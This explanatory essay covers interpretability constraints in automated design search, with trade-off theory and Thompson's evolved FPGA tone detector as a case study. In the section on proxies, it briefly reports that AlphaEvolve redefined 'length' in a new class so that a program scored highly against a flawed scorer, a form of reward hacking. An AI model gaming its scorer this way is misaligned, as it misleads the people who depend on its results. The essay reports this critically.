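# Interpretability constraints on automated design search and their cost to performance

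## What does it mean to require a discovered design to be interpretable?

In automated design search, a computer procedure generates many candidate designs, scores them and keeps the best, so no person designs the result. *From Performance to Understanding* (van Stein, Kononova and Bäck, 2025) traces it to the 1960s, when researchers in the United States and Germany proposed the first evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidates and produce new ones by mutation, recombination and selection. Engineers and scientists now use such searches to find circuits, formulas, neural networks and computer programs. Some of these designs work well but are very hard to understand. People responsible for a design may therefore want to restrict the search to designs they can understand and control, but this could exclude the best ones. How much performance they lose, if any, depends on what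 they require and where in the search they require it.

### The search loop

An automated design search needs a space of candidates, a way of proposing the next candidate, and a way of scoring it. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) sorts methods for designing neural networks by these three parts, which apply equally well to other kinds of search. A candidate's score is called its fitness. The search budget is the number of candidates the search may try, or the amount of computing it may use, before it stops.

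In genetic programming, the candidates are formulas or programs, which the computer usually treats as trees. A tutorial by Poli gives the example max(x·x, x+3·y), where max is at the root, multiplication and addition are on the branches, and x, y and 3 are the leaves. The user specifies the permitted leaves and functions, a fitness measure, some settings for the run and a stopping rule. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another. If x·x from another formula replaces 3·y, the child is max(x·x, x+x·x). Mutation replaces a random branch with a new one. Every child uses the leaves and functions the user chose, but nothing in the basic procedure keeps the formula or program short.

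Neural architecture search (NAS) looks for the structure of a neural network, meaning the number, type and width of its layers and how they connect. Even the small example in *pTNAS* (2024), a network with six hidden layers and five possible widths for each, has 5⁶ = 15,625 candidates. An evolutionary NAS method picks a parent network, adds or removes a layer or changes a setting, trains the child, measures its accuracy on data held back from training, and adds it to the population. Other methods propose candidates by reinforcement learning or by following gradients. Scoring takes the most computation, because the straightforward way to score a structure is to train it. One early search that Elsken and colleagues describe used 800 graphics processors for three to four weeks. Training also sets the network's weights, so even a simple structure can contain thousands of learned numbers that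 nobody chose.

Since 2023 researchers have also used large language models to write the mutations. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. In each round, the system gives the language model a parent program from a database, along with other earlier attempts and their scores, and prompts it for an edit. The system then applies the edit, scores the new program and stores the result. AlphaEvolve evolves files of hundreds of lines using thousands of samples from the model, whereas its predecessor FunSearch evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines and used millions.

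In AlphaEvolve, people designed the search loop and the model only generates proposals. *AgentDiscover* (2026) lets an agent run the search too, while a separate verifier does the scoring.

### Understanding a design and controlling it

A design is interpretable if a qualified person can follow its working well enough to predict its behaviour and change it. One of AlphaEvolve's results makes a good test case. Google's data centres use a system named Borg to assign computing jobs to machines, and AlphaEvolve found a new rule for ranking the machines that could take a given job. Write c for the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m for the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine a priority of

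−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest value. Take a job that would use half the free processor capacity and half the free memory on one machine, but 20% and 80% on another. The priorities come to −3 and −5.25, so the job should go to the first machine. The sum c + m is the same in both cases and the ratios make the whole difference: they penalise a lopsided fit, which would leave a machine out of memory with its processor half idle. An engineer who reads the rule can work this out with a pencil, and one who cares less about balance knows which terms to shrink.

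Human control is a different property. It is people's ability to steer or stop the search, reject its results, and alter or override the design once it is in use. An opaque design can be under fairly tight control, the simplest example being an opaque controller with an off switch. The Borg rule ranks only machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so even a terrible ranking cannot put a job on a machine without room for it. The system around the rule provides that protection, and would do so equally well if the rule were a neural network with a million weights. Conversely, a driver can do nothing about a ten-line braking rule fixed in a chip with no manual release, even though the rule is perfectly readable. Understanding helps with control, since an operator has to know when to use the off switch, but requiring one does not guarantee the other, and the two requirements may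 well reduce performance by different amounts.

Interpretability is also a matter of degree and depends on the reader, as Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) note in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*. They reserve the word for models, such as small decision trees, that a person can follow without outside aids. They use "explainability" for the weaker property that a person can gain some insight into a model with the help of an explanation, even where the model's exact logic is too complex to trace. A post-hoc explanation is an explanation of this kind made after the search has found the design. It might list the inputs that mattered most, or fit a simple model to the design's behaviour near one case.

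Zhou and colleagues report a growing consensus for building in interpretability where possible. Post-hoc explanations rarely cover a model's whole decision process, and because they approximate it, they can also be wrong. The argument for using them anyway is that some problems can't be solved with an interpretable model. Zhou and colleagues define a problem's complexity as the complexity of the simplest model that captures its behaviour to the desired accuracy. When this is high, no model that a person could follow will be accurate enough. That seems right, but nobody can compute this minimum in general, so a team with an excellent opaque design usually can't tell whether the problem required an opaque design or the search stopped before finding an interpretable one.

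Designs found by searching over program code can still need post-hoc explanations, even though programmers can read code. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, gave AlphaEvolve to 11 mathematicians, who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. A run can produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. The programs were in ordinary Python, but the mathematicians mostly didn't read them. They relied on post-hoc explanations instead. They looked at the curve of scores, the mathematical objects that the programs had built, pictures of those objects, and short summaries by a language model that gave only a vague idea of each program's strategy.

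### Proxies

A search may score thousands of candidates, too many for a person to study and report how well they understood each one. Researchers therefore use an interpretability proxy, a measurable stand-in such as the length of a formula, the number of connections in a network, or how cleanly a network's internal parts separate different concepts. Proxies are quick to compute and consistent, but they only loosely track how well a person would understand the design. A six-symbol formula may contain a constant nobody can explain, while a 300-line program that handles 50 cases in the same way is tedious to read but easy to understand.

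A mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues reported a sharper example, in which AlphaEvolve "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". The program earned a high score because the scoring function didn't measure what its author intended. A trick like this takes only a few lines, so it would do well on any test of brevity, but a reader who assumed that "length" had its usual meaning would misunderstand the program.

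How a search uses a complexity measure also matters. AlphaEvolve may record program length and code complexity, but according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it uses them to keep the population varied. A search that uses them this way doesn't particularly favor short programs.

### Where the requirement can enter

People can write the requirement into the space of allowed designs. A user of genetic programming might permit only arithmetic and trees of at most ten nodes. Every design the search produces then meets these limits, which are a proxy for interpretability but don't guarantee it. Elsken and colleagues note that in NAS, using prior knowledge about good designs makes the space smaller and the search easier, but also introduces a human bias that may keep the search from finding building blocks beyond what people already know.

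The requirement can instead go into the fitness function, as a penalty or as a second objective. With a penalty, the search ranks candidates by performance minus some weight times complexity. With a second objective, it scores performance and complexity separately. For qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity, AlphaEvolve can use a separate language model to grade each program, and it uses the grade alongside the other scores. The user can also have the system discard programs that fail the criterion. This has much the same effect as narrowing the search space, except that the search has already used some of its compute on the discarded programs.

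A third option is human review. Google's chip designers checked AlphaEvolve's rewrite of an arithmetic circuit before it was integrated into a processor, and Novikov and colleagues had experts confirm that some optimised code was correct for all possible inputs. Reviewers can apply standards that nobody wrote down. In *The intersection of Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, Bacardit, Brownlee and colleagues (2022) give the example of a worker who would prefer not to stay late on Fridays, a preference that typically emerges only when somebody looks at the finished schedule. People can also review a design search while it is running. The mathematicians using AlphaEvolve often started a short exploratory run, watched its progress, and restarted it with a changed specification.

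Finally, people can let the search run freely and translate the result afterwards. Bacardit and colleagues point to work that uses genetic programming to grow a decision tree that imitates a black-box model, meaning a model that people judge only by its inputs and outputs. Symbolic distillation similarly fits a short formula to a trained neural network. A team that deploys the translation accepts whatever accuracy was lost in producing it. The team can avoid that loss by deploying the original and keeping the translation as an explanation, but the explanation may fail in exactly the unusual cases where somebody will want to consult it.

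Second objectives need one more idea, the Pareto front. Suppose a search has found three formulas:

| Formula | Accuracy | Length in symbols |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 5 |
| Q | 94% | 20 |
| R | 92% | 40 |

Q is more accurate and shorter than R, so there is no reason to choose R. Either P or Q could be a reasonable choice, because each is better than the other on one objective. P and Q make up the Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one objective without being worse on another.

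The same table shows how the forms of the requirement differ. A cap of ten symbols leaves only P and lowers accuracy by four points, while a cap of 30 doesn't lower it, since Q satisfies the cap. A penalty of λ points per symbol gives P a total of 90 − 5λ and Q 94 − 20λ, so the search picks P instead of Q once λ exceeds 4/15 (about 0.27). The user has to choose λ before the search, usually without knowing where that threshold lies. A search with two objectives returns both formulas, and the user can decide afterwards whether four more points of accuracy are worth 15 more symbols.

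### The cost of the constraint

The cost of a requirement is the performance that it takes away at a given search budget B:

C(B) = E[best score without the constraint at budget B] − E[best score with it at budget B]

E stands for the expected value, the average over many runs. We average because these searches involve chance, so two runs with identical settings can give different results. A positive C means the constraint lowers performance.

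Both searches must get the same budget; otherwise the difference in their results partly reflects a difference in computing. *CodeEvolve* (2025) meets this condition for only some of its comparisons. It tests its system against two open-source rivals under matched configurations and budgets, but has to rely on published results for AlphaEvolve. The budget is sometimes easy to count. In the AlphaEvolve experiments of *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), every evaluation has a fixed time limit, so the processor hours spent on evaluation grow in proportion to the number of calls to the language model. Hours of human review are harder to include, and B as defined here leaves them out. A requirement that causes no loss of performance at equal B may therefore still take up a lot of an expert's week.

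C(B) can be negative because real searches stop long before they have evaluated every design. This couldn't happen with unlimited search, since the best design in part of a space is never better than the best in the whole space. In the earlier example of 15,625 networks, a budget of 1,000 evaluations covers at most 6.4% of the space in a free search. If a constraint allows only three of the five widths, 3⁶ = 729 candidates remain, and the search can evaluate them all. Whether it finds a better network than the free search depends on whether good networks are common among those 729.

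Restricting a search has improved its results in practice, although the restriction had nothing to do with interpretability. Elsken and colleagues describe a NAS project in which researchers searched for a small repeating block instead of a whole network. The researchers estimated that this search was seven times faster than their earlier one, and it found better networks. Extra objectives can also help. Novikov and colleagues found that having AlphaEvolve optimise several scores often improved the one they cared about. They suggest this may be because programs that excel on different measures give the language model more varied material to work from.

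A design's score during the search can differ greatly from its performance in use. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of four AlphaEvolve-type systems. Some of the tasks were programming contest problems in which a public score guided the search and a private set of tests was held out. They re-scored 30 pairs of runs and problems on the private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on, meaning that their public gains did not carry over. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

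This affects C directly. A free search might find a design that scores 99 by exploiting a loophole but is worth 80 in use, while the constrained search finds one that scores 92 and is worth 90. By the search's own score, the constraint lowers performance by seven points, but in use it raises performance by ten. Search scores can also understate the loss from the constraint, if the readable design is the one that fits the test conditions too closely. Google's engineers measured the Borg rule's performance in a simulator fed with past workloads during the search, on recent workloads that the search had never seen, and across the whole fleet after deployment. Few experiments comparing constrained with unconstrained search go that far, and a value of C calculated from search scores alone may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

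## Must a constraint on the search lower the best result it finds?

There is a short argument that a constraint can never improve the result. Let D be the set of all candidate designs, I the subset that meets the requirement, and f(x) the performance of design x. Then

max f(x) over I ≤ max f(x) over D

because the best design in I is also in D, where a free search could have picked it. The two sides are equal when at least one of the best designs happens to be interpretable. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) gives the same condition for predictive models: a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

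The argument doesn't depend on what "interpretable" means, and would apply equally to a rule that every formula must contain an even number of symbols. It also doesn't give the size of the loss, which could be zero or the whole difference between a design that works and one that doesn't. And it compares true maxima, whereas a real search returns the highest-scoring candidate it tried, and the score may be wrong. Either an incomplete search or a wrong score can make the constrained search return the better design.

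### A search that stops early

Suppose a search draws candidates at random. In the free space, one candidate in 10,000 scores above 0.90 and one in 50,000 scores above 0.95. In the constrained space, one in 100 scores above 0.90 and none scores above 0.95. These numbers are consistent only if the constrained space makes up at most 0.8% of the free one. If each draw has probability p of exceeding a given score, the chance that at least one of n independent draws exceeds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

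| Trials | Free search, above 0.90 | Constrained search, above 0.90 | Free search, above 0.95 | Constrained search, above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 63.4% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.996% | 2.0% | 0 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | almost exactly 100% | 86.5% | 0 |

A team that needs 0.90 and has no use for more should accept the constraint at any of these budgets, although by 100,000 trials the constraint makes little difference. A team that needs 0.95 has to search the free space, even though a search of 1,000 trials will miss that target 98% of the time.

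Most teams want the highest score they can get. To find when the constraint stops helping them, we can simplify by counting designs below 0.90 as 0.85, those between 0.90 and 0.95 as 0.92, and those above 0.95 as 0.97. The cost of the constraint, C(B), is then −0.044 at 100 trials, −0.062 at 1,000 and +0.043 at 100,000. It crosses zero at about 16,000 trials. A team running hour-long simulations on one machine would need nearly two years to run that many, while a team whose tests take a millisecond would need 16 seconds. The same constraint on the same problem could therefore help the first team and hurt the second.

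Evolutionary searches don't draw candidates independently, since children inherit most of their structure from parents that scored well. The crossing point may therefore come earlier, because the free search soon stops sampling poor regions. A constraint could also rule out intermediate designs that would have led to good interpretable ones. The figure of 16,000 therefore applies only to the example.

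The example also makes good designs much more common in the constrained space, but a constraint doesn't guarantee this. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) gives a case where the constraint makes the search harder. A loan rule might approve applicants who are employed and have no defaults, or who own a house and have no debts, or who have a guarantor and are over 21. This rule is easy to read, but unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no algorithm that has to output a rule of this form can always learn it from examples in a time that grows only as a power of the number of inputs.

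The problem becomes tractable if the algorithm may write the same rule in a longer form. Taking one condition from each alternative gives eight clauses, such as "employed, or owns a house, or has a guarantor", and an applicant satisfies the original rule exactly when all eight clauses hold. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are (2 × 20)³ = 64,000 possible clauses. A learner can start with all of them and remove each one that some approved applicant fails. The remaining list may be far too long to read. Both forms can express a perfect rule, so by the subset argument the constraint does not lower the best possible result. On a large problem, however, the unconstrained search could succeed within a budget at which the constrained search fails.

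### A score that is only an estimate

If 1,000 classifiers guess at random and each is tested on 100 cases, the best will score about 66%, even though they all have a true accuracy of 50%. If a constraint leaves only ten of them, the best will score about 58%. The constraint lowers the best search score by eight points but doesn't lower true accuracy at all. When candidates differ in quality, the unconstrained search also has more chances to choose a lucky design over a good one.

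Dziugaite and colleagues analyse when this effect outweighs the subset argument. They consider yes-or-no classifiers learned from m examples, and treat an interpretability requirement as a restriction to some subset of the classifiers. They split the error of the learned classifier into two parts:

error = (error of the best classifier in the class) + (extra error from having to choose using a sample)

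These are the approximation error and the estimation error. By the subset argument, a constraint can't lower the approximation error. But it tends to lower the estimation error, which has an upper bound of order √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way.

Suppose a constraint reduces d from 1,000 to 10. With m = 10,000 examples, √(d/m) falls from 0.32 to 0.03. With ten million, it falls from 0.01 to 0.001. These figures are upper bounds on estimation error that leave out a constant, so only their trend is meaningful. With few examples, the constraint may remove a lot of estimation error, which can outweigh any approximation error it adds. With very many, there is almost no estimation error to remove, so any added approximation error is a net loss.

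The analysis requires that the criterion for interpretability not depend on the training examples. A cap on classifier length meets this condition, but a reviewer would violate it by looking at how each classifier handled the training cases before deciding whether it makes sense.

Extending this result from classifiers to evolutionary search or NAS is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because those searches also select designs by their performance on a limited set of cases. The result only covers overfitting to chance patterns in those cases. It doesn't cover loopholes in the scorer, such as AlphaEvolve's redefinition of "length", which more tests with the same faulty scorer won't expose.

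### Near-ties and the Rashomon set

So far, constrained searches have done better than unconstrained ones only when the budget or the data was limited. Rudin (2018) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calling it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. She limits this claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of age, income and number of past arrests. On such data, she writes, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers and much simpler ones.

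Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that uses more than 130 factors. But experts designed COMPAS, so matching it is weak evidence about what an unrestricted search could find. Rudin also says that standard machine learning tools predict reoffending about as well as interpretable ones do, and that comparison is more relevant.

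In another of her cases, a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose, and fixing these improved predictions significantly. C(B) compares two searches on the same problem with the same scorer, so it does not measure any benefit from understanding one result and posing a better problem next time.

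Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that for many datasets a large number of different models are almost equally accurate, so some of them are likely to be simple. They call these models the Rashomon set, a term they take from the statistician Leo Breiman, who was referring to a film in which four characters describe the same crime differently. A model is in the set if its training error is within θ of the lowest in the class. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in the class that belong to the set.

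Their simplest theorems use the same arithmetic as the finite-budget example. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 models are nearly optimal, and that the "simple" models are chosen at random from the 100,000. Then 526 simple models are enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that the lowest training error among them is close to the lowest true error in the full class. If only 0.1% are nearly optimal, the same guarantee requires 5,156 simple models.

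Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would choose a simple class at random. This matters for any constraint that removes a whole kind of behaviour. If every good model needs four inputs, a class limited to three contains none of them, however many there are. Random selection therefore shows what happens when simple models are spread evenly among the others, but it is a poor guide to a constraint that confines them to one region of the model space.

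A further theorem replaces randomness with two conditions. Every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model close to it, and the loss must be smooth, so that models close together have similar errors. A large Rashomon set then contains many simple models. But the closeness condition can be demanding, as the approximation results listed in the paper show. A step function with N levels can approximate any function with values between 0 and 1 to within 1/(2N), so an accuracy of 0.01 takes 50 levels. When a fixed grid of steps approximates a smooth function of ten inputs, halving the guaranteed error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many steps. Nobody could follow a function with thousands of steps, even though it may belong to a mathematically simple class.

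The guarantee about true error has a different weakness, which the paper acknowledges. It requires a simple model whose true error is near the minimum, and no one can check from a sample whether such a model exists. A team can instead run several standard algorithms. If very different methods reach about the same accuracy without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to be worthwhile. The authors also examined 52 public datasets, using decision trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. In all 52, the lowest training error fell at first as the class grew, then stayed roughly constant. The share of good models shrank, so past a certain point extra complexity mostly added bad models.

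Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can take a lot of work. Rudin concedes that constrained problems are generally harder than unconstrained ones, and that methods which add one condition at a time may use 200 conditions where five would do. It is then hard to tell whether the constraint or the algorithm caused a poor result. An experiment that compares a strong unconstrained search with a weak constrained one will overstate how much the constraint lowers performance.

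### When the scorer is exact

Many design problems have no sampling noise. In a search for the smallest circuit that adds two numbers correctly, with each candidate checked by proof, a circuit with 100 gates beats one with 101, and no new data will reverse that order. The Rashomon argument may not apply to such problems, because its supporters attribute many of the near-ties to noise.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe the mechanism in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. Random errors in the labels make training performance a worse guide to performance on new cases. An analyst who notices this during validation moves to a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction of the models are nearly as good as the best in that class. Noise also directly enlarges the Rashomon set, which is the set of near-optimal models. The researchers randomly flipped up to 25% of the labels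 in 12 datasets and counted the near-optimal decision trees of depth four. On average the count rose with the noise, and the datasets that were cleaner to begin with had fewer such trees.

They also prove a limit on how much near-optimal classifiers can disagree. If the best model's error is L, the average share of cases on which two near-optimal patterns of predictions differ is at most

2(L + θ)(1 − L − θ) + 2θ

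With θ = 0.01 and a best model that is wrong 30% of the time, this upper limit is 0.45. If the best model makes no errors, the limit falls to 0.04. If θ is also 0, only models with no errors are accepted, so they all make the same predictions on the data and the limit is zero. Semenova and colleagues have no matching lower limit, and say that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

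The argument is therefore much weaker with an exact scorer, although ties can arise in other ways. A readable program may compute the same thing as an unreadable one and tie with it exactly. Scores can be coarse, as when many schedules finish on the same day. Users may also accept a design that is 1% worse than the best, which makes θ positive without any noise. And if a problem's unique best solution is simple, a small Rashomon set does no harm. Whether any of these applies depends on the problem. When the goal is to break a record on an exact score, a near-tie counts as a failure, and the theorems give almost no reason to expect that a simple design will be good enough.

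Clean data also weakens the statistical case for simplicity. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that when the best model in a class has almost no error, estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. Suppose the free class has a capacity (a measure like d) of 1,000 and contains a nearly perfect model, while the constrained class has a capacity of 50 and does not. With 100,000 examples, and again leaving out constants, the estimation error is 1,000/100,000 = 0.01 for the free class and √(50/100,000) = 0.022 for the constrained one. The simpler class has the larger estimation error here, even though simplicity is supposed to reduce it.

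The finite-budget argument still holds because it does not depend on noise. A constraint can help even an exact search by directing it to a region where good designs are common.

### Putting a price on simplicity

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, define the price as a Pareto front, which gives the lowest error any model can achieve at each level of interpretability. Their measure of interpretability assumes that people read a model one piece at a time. A reader might take in a linear formula coefficient by coefficient, or a decision tree split by split. The simplest version of the measure counts these steps, which gives familiar proxies such as the number of nonzero coefficients.

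Counting steps ignores how accurate the intermediate models are, as their example of predicting a child's age from height and weight shows. The most accurate linear model is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, in normalised units, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Starting with the height term gives an intermediate model with an error of 1.13. Starting with the weight term gives an error of 4.74, worse than the 2.04 from using neither input, because heavier children tend to be older but the coefficient on weight is negative. Requiring the first step to be as accurate as possible on its own lowers its error to 0.42, but the best two-step model reachable from there has an error of 0.39 instead of 0.25.

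The price of interpretability on this one dataset is therefore zero if a model with two coefficients counts as readable, and 0.14 if each step must also be the best available. Bertsimas and colleagues let the user adjust the balance with a parameter γ, where a large γ favours few steps and a small one favours steps that each make sense on their own. Any price they report holds only for one definition of interpretability, one class of models and one dataset. They define the price using the best possible models, so in principle it can never be negative. When an exact solution takes too long, they use approximate methods, and the measured price then partly depends on how good the approximation is.

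In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove a result that looks much harsher. They study the ranking of applicants, for example for jobs or loans. A simple rule sorts applicants into groups, each defined by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, and scores everyone in a group by the group's average productivity. Under the paper's conditions, every such rule is strictly improvable: some other rule does at least as well at every admission rate, on both the productivity of those admitted and the share who come from a disadvantaged group, and does better on both at some rate.

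Their worked example can be filled in with numbers. Half of the applicants belong to the disadvantaged group. There are two qualifications, and applicants with both have a productivity of 1, while all others are close to 0. In the advantaged group, 90% have the first qualification and 80% the second, independently of each other. In the disadvantaged group, the figures are 10% and about 20%. A rule that looks only at the first qualification ranks half of all applicants at the top. Their average productivity is about 0.74, and 10% of them are disadvantaged. A second rule first admits the disadvantaged applicants who have both qualifications, about 1% of all applicants, and keeps everyone else in the same order. This rule never lowers the average productivity of those admitted or the share of them who are disadvantaged, and it raises both whenever fewer than half of the applicants get in.

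The proof assumes that the true productivity of every type of applicant is known, so there is no estimation error for a simple rule to reduce. It also assumes that different groupings never have exactly equal averages by coincidence, and that the more productive a type of applicant is, the more the advantaged group is over-represented in it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that simpler models often do better on new data. Their definition of "simple" is also narrow. It excludes the improved rule above because one of the rule's groups mixes applicants in a way that no list of fixed features describes, yet most people could learn the rule in under a minute. The theorem therefore shows that one proxy for interpretability lowers performance, and in this example a readable rule avoids that loss.

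These results are compatible. Bertsimas and colleagues and Kleinberg and Mullainathan take the scores as given and compare the best available models, so simplicity cannot help. Dziugaite and colleagues allow for scores estimated from a sample, and find that requiring simplicity can lower or raise performance. A "strictly improvable" model can also be in the Rashomon set. For example, a simple model whose error is 0.1 percentage points above the minimum is improvable, but it is in the set for θ = 1%. The disagreement is about how large the performance gap usually is. Rudin expects it to be negligible for structured data, but none of the theorems can confirm this, because it depends on which problems people actually have.

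## What did evolution build when engineers' rules were lifted?

Electronics is a good field to search for a large gap because engineers exclude so many possible circuits before they start. A chip's behaviour depends on interactions among all its pieces of metal, oxide and silicon, and nobody can design with equations for all of them at once. Engineers therefore divide a circuit into modules they can understand separately, and limit how one module can affect another. Most digital circuits also have a clock, a regular pulse that fixes when the parts may change state. These rules keep circuits understandable but exclude most of what the same components could do.

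Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, spent much of the 1990s testing whether the circuits excluded by engineers' rules include better ones. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson (1999) set out three hypotheses: conventional methods use only small regions of the space of possible circuits, evolutionary algorithms can explore outside those regions, and the designs they find there can be better in some sense. He judged the first two true and called the third a good working hypothesis. He wrote that useful circuits of this kind were "in sight", so he was not yet claiming to have one.

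### A tone detector without a clock

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the best-known of these circuits, which was evolved to tell two tones apart. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. The chip had 64 × 64 small logic units, called cells, and the search controlled a 10 × 10 corner. Each cell in the corner connected only to its immediate neighbours, and 1,800 bits specified the whole corner.

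The input was a square wave of either 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and the output had to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and at zero for the other. With a clock this is trivial, since a circuit can count the ticks in each cycle. Thompson supplied no clock or off-chip components. A cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the cycles last 0.1 and 1 milliseconds, roughly 100,000 times longer. Many people thought the task was impossible. He also dropped the rules about structure, so the search could connect cells in loops and nothing favored modular designs.

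The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. The computer loaded each one into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and scored the result:

fitness ∝ |k₁ × (total output during 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total output during 10 kHz bursts)|

Thompson adjusted the constants k₁ and k₂, which were almost equal, so that a plain wire from input to output would score zero. Without this adjustment, quirks of the measurement had made this useless circuit a dead end for the search. He also needed a score that rewarded small improvements. Earlier attempts, which recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, had failed.

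None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson wrote that some of the intermediate waveforms would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The cells are physically analogue amplifiers and were behaving that way, with voltages between the two logic levels. The run continued to generation 5,000, for a total of about 250,000 five-second tests, or two weeks of testing.

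Thompson then tested which cells the circuit needed. A program picked cells at random, held each at a constant value, and left it that way if performance didn't drop. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. A few of these had no wired path to the output. One of them didn't send its own result anywhere, but holding that cell constant badly degraded the circuit's performance.

Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed much more silicon than the evolved circuit's 32 cells, but added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". He didn't run the same search with the usual design rules in place. A fair comparison is also hard to define, because the experiment withheld the clock as well as removing the rules, and a conventional designer would want a clock. In a product that already has one, a conventional tone detector might need little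 silicon, and lifting the rules would then save little.

### What months of analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell then spent months working out how the circuit functioned. Gordon and Bentley report in their review of the field, *On Evolvable Hardware*, that the two called it "bizarre" and that some of its mechanisms remained unexplained.

Researchers explained much of the circuit's behavior by drawing it as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate. They found three interacting parts. When the input goes high, it breaks all the loops in the first two parts, which settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds, while the third part holds the output steady. When the input falls again, the first part starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the input was high. The other two parts convert this difference into a steady 5 volts or zero within 200 nanoseconds.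 The unconnected cells lie beside or on the paths of signals whose timing is critical, and disturbing these cells changes the delays.

Nobody could explain how the circuit stores the length of the pulse. The input stays high for 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and for 50 at 10 kHz, but the circuit is inactive for nearly all of that time, and its power consumption falls to the resting level. A detector for very short pulses found none circulating. Neither a software simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced the behaviour. The researchers guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but they couldn't confirm it.

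This partial account could still support a prediction about the circuit's long-term behaviour, even though the core of the mechanism stayed unknown. Engineers worry that a circuit full of loops might run correctly for months and then switch into some other pattern, which a five-second test would never reveal. Such a failure is very unlikely here because every high pulse resets the whole circuit to the same logical state. The design is therefore interpretable in some respects and opaque in others, under the definition used so far.

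The evolved circuit can work without a clock because it uses a physical effect that designers normally ignore. It is opaque because we don't know what that effect is. If someone identified the capacitance, the circuit would become much easier to understand and would work exactly as well, so the opacity itself did not produce the gain. However, a team that accepted only circuits it could simulate would have rejected this one and lost that gain.

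### Heat and other pieces of silicon

The same reliance on physical detail made the circuit sensitive to temperature. At about 31 °C, the output was steady at 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and at zero for any below 1.6 kHz, well clear of the 10 kHz and 1 kHz test tones. Heating or cooling the chip shifts these thresholds, because the circuit's only time reference is the behaviour of its own components. Thompson reports that it worked perfectly over the ten-degree range in which the search had tested it. The output was no longer steady for the 10 kHz tone at 43.0 °C, which he reached by putting a 60-watt light bulb near the chip, or for the 1 kHz tone at 23.5 °C, which he reached by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

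He also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's fitness fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness there, and 100 further generations restored perfect performance. When he moved this new population back, the same thing happened in reverse. Performance also got worse on a different chip of the same model.

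Gordon and Bentley call the design not portable. That is correct for the single best circuit, but a 7% loss is milder than the phrase suggests, and the repair was quick. Testing all 50 members in a new place takes about four minutes, and 100 generations take about seven hours, compared with two weeks for the original run. A manufacturer might still refuse to do this for every chip it sells. The score is also an average over half-second bursts, so a 7% loss could mean the output is briefly wrong very often, which a receiver of digital data can't tolerate.

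*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), a Bell Labs paper, describes a search on FPGAs for circuits that switch on and off at a chosen frequency. It reports that the search got close to its target frequencies, but that the results varied with temperature and with the particular piece of silicon. Here too, performance under the conditions of the search overstated what a user would get.

### Evolving for robustness

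Thompson proposed a remedy that doesn't restore the design rules. The search would test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, and score it on how well it worked across all of them. Because the chips can run at the same time, this would take no longer than testing on one chip.

According to Gordon and Bentley, he later took the final population of the tone experiment and evolved it further on five chips held at the limits of a specified range of conditions. These included temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, and the circuit's position on the chip. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases. This was not guaranteed, since five chips can't represent every combination of conditions.

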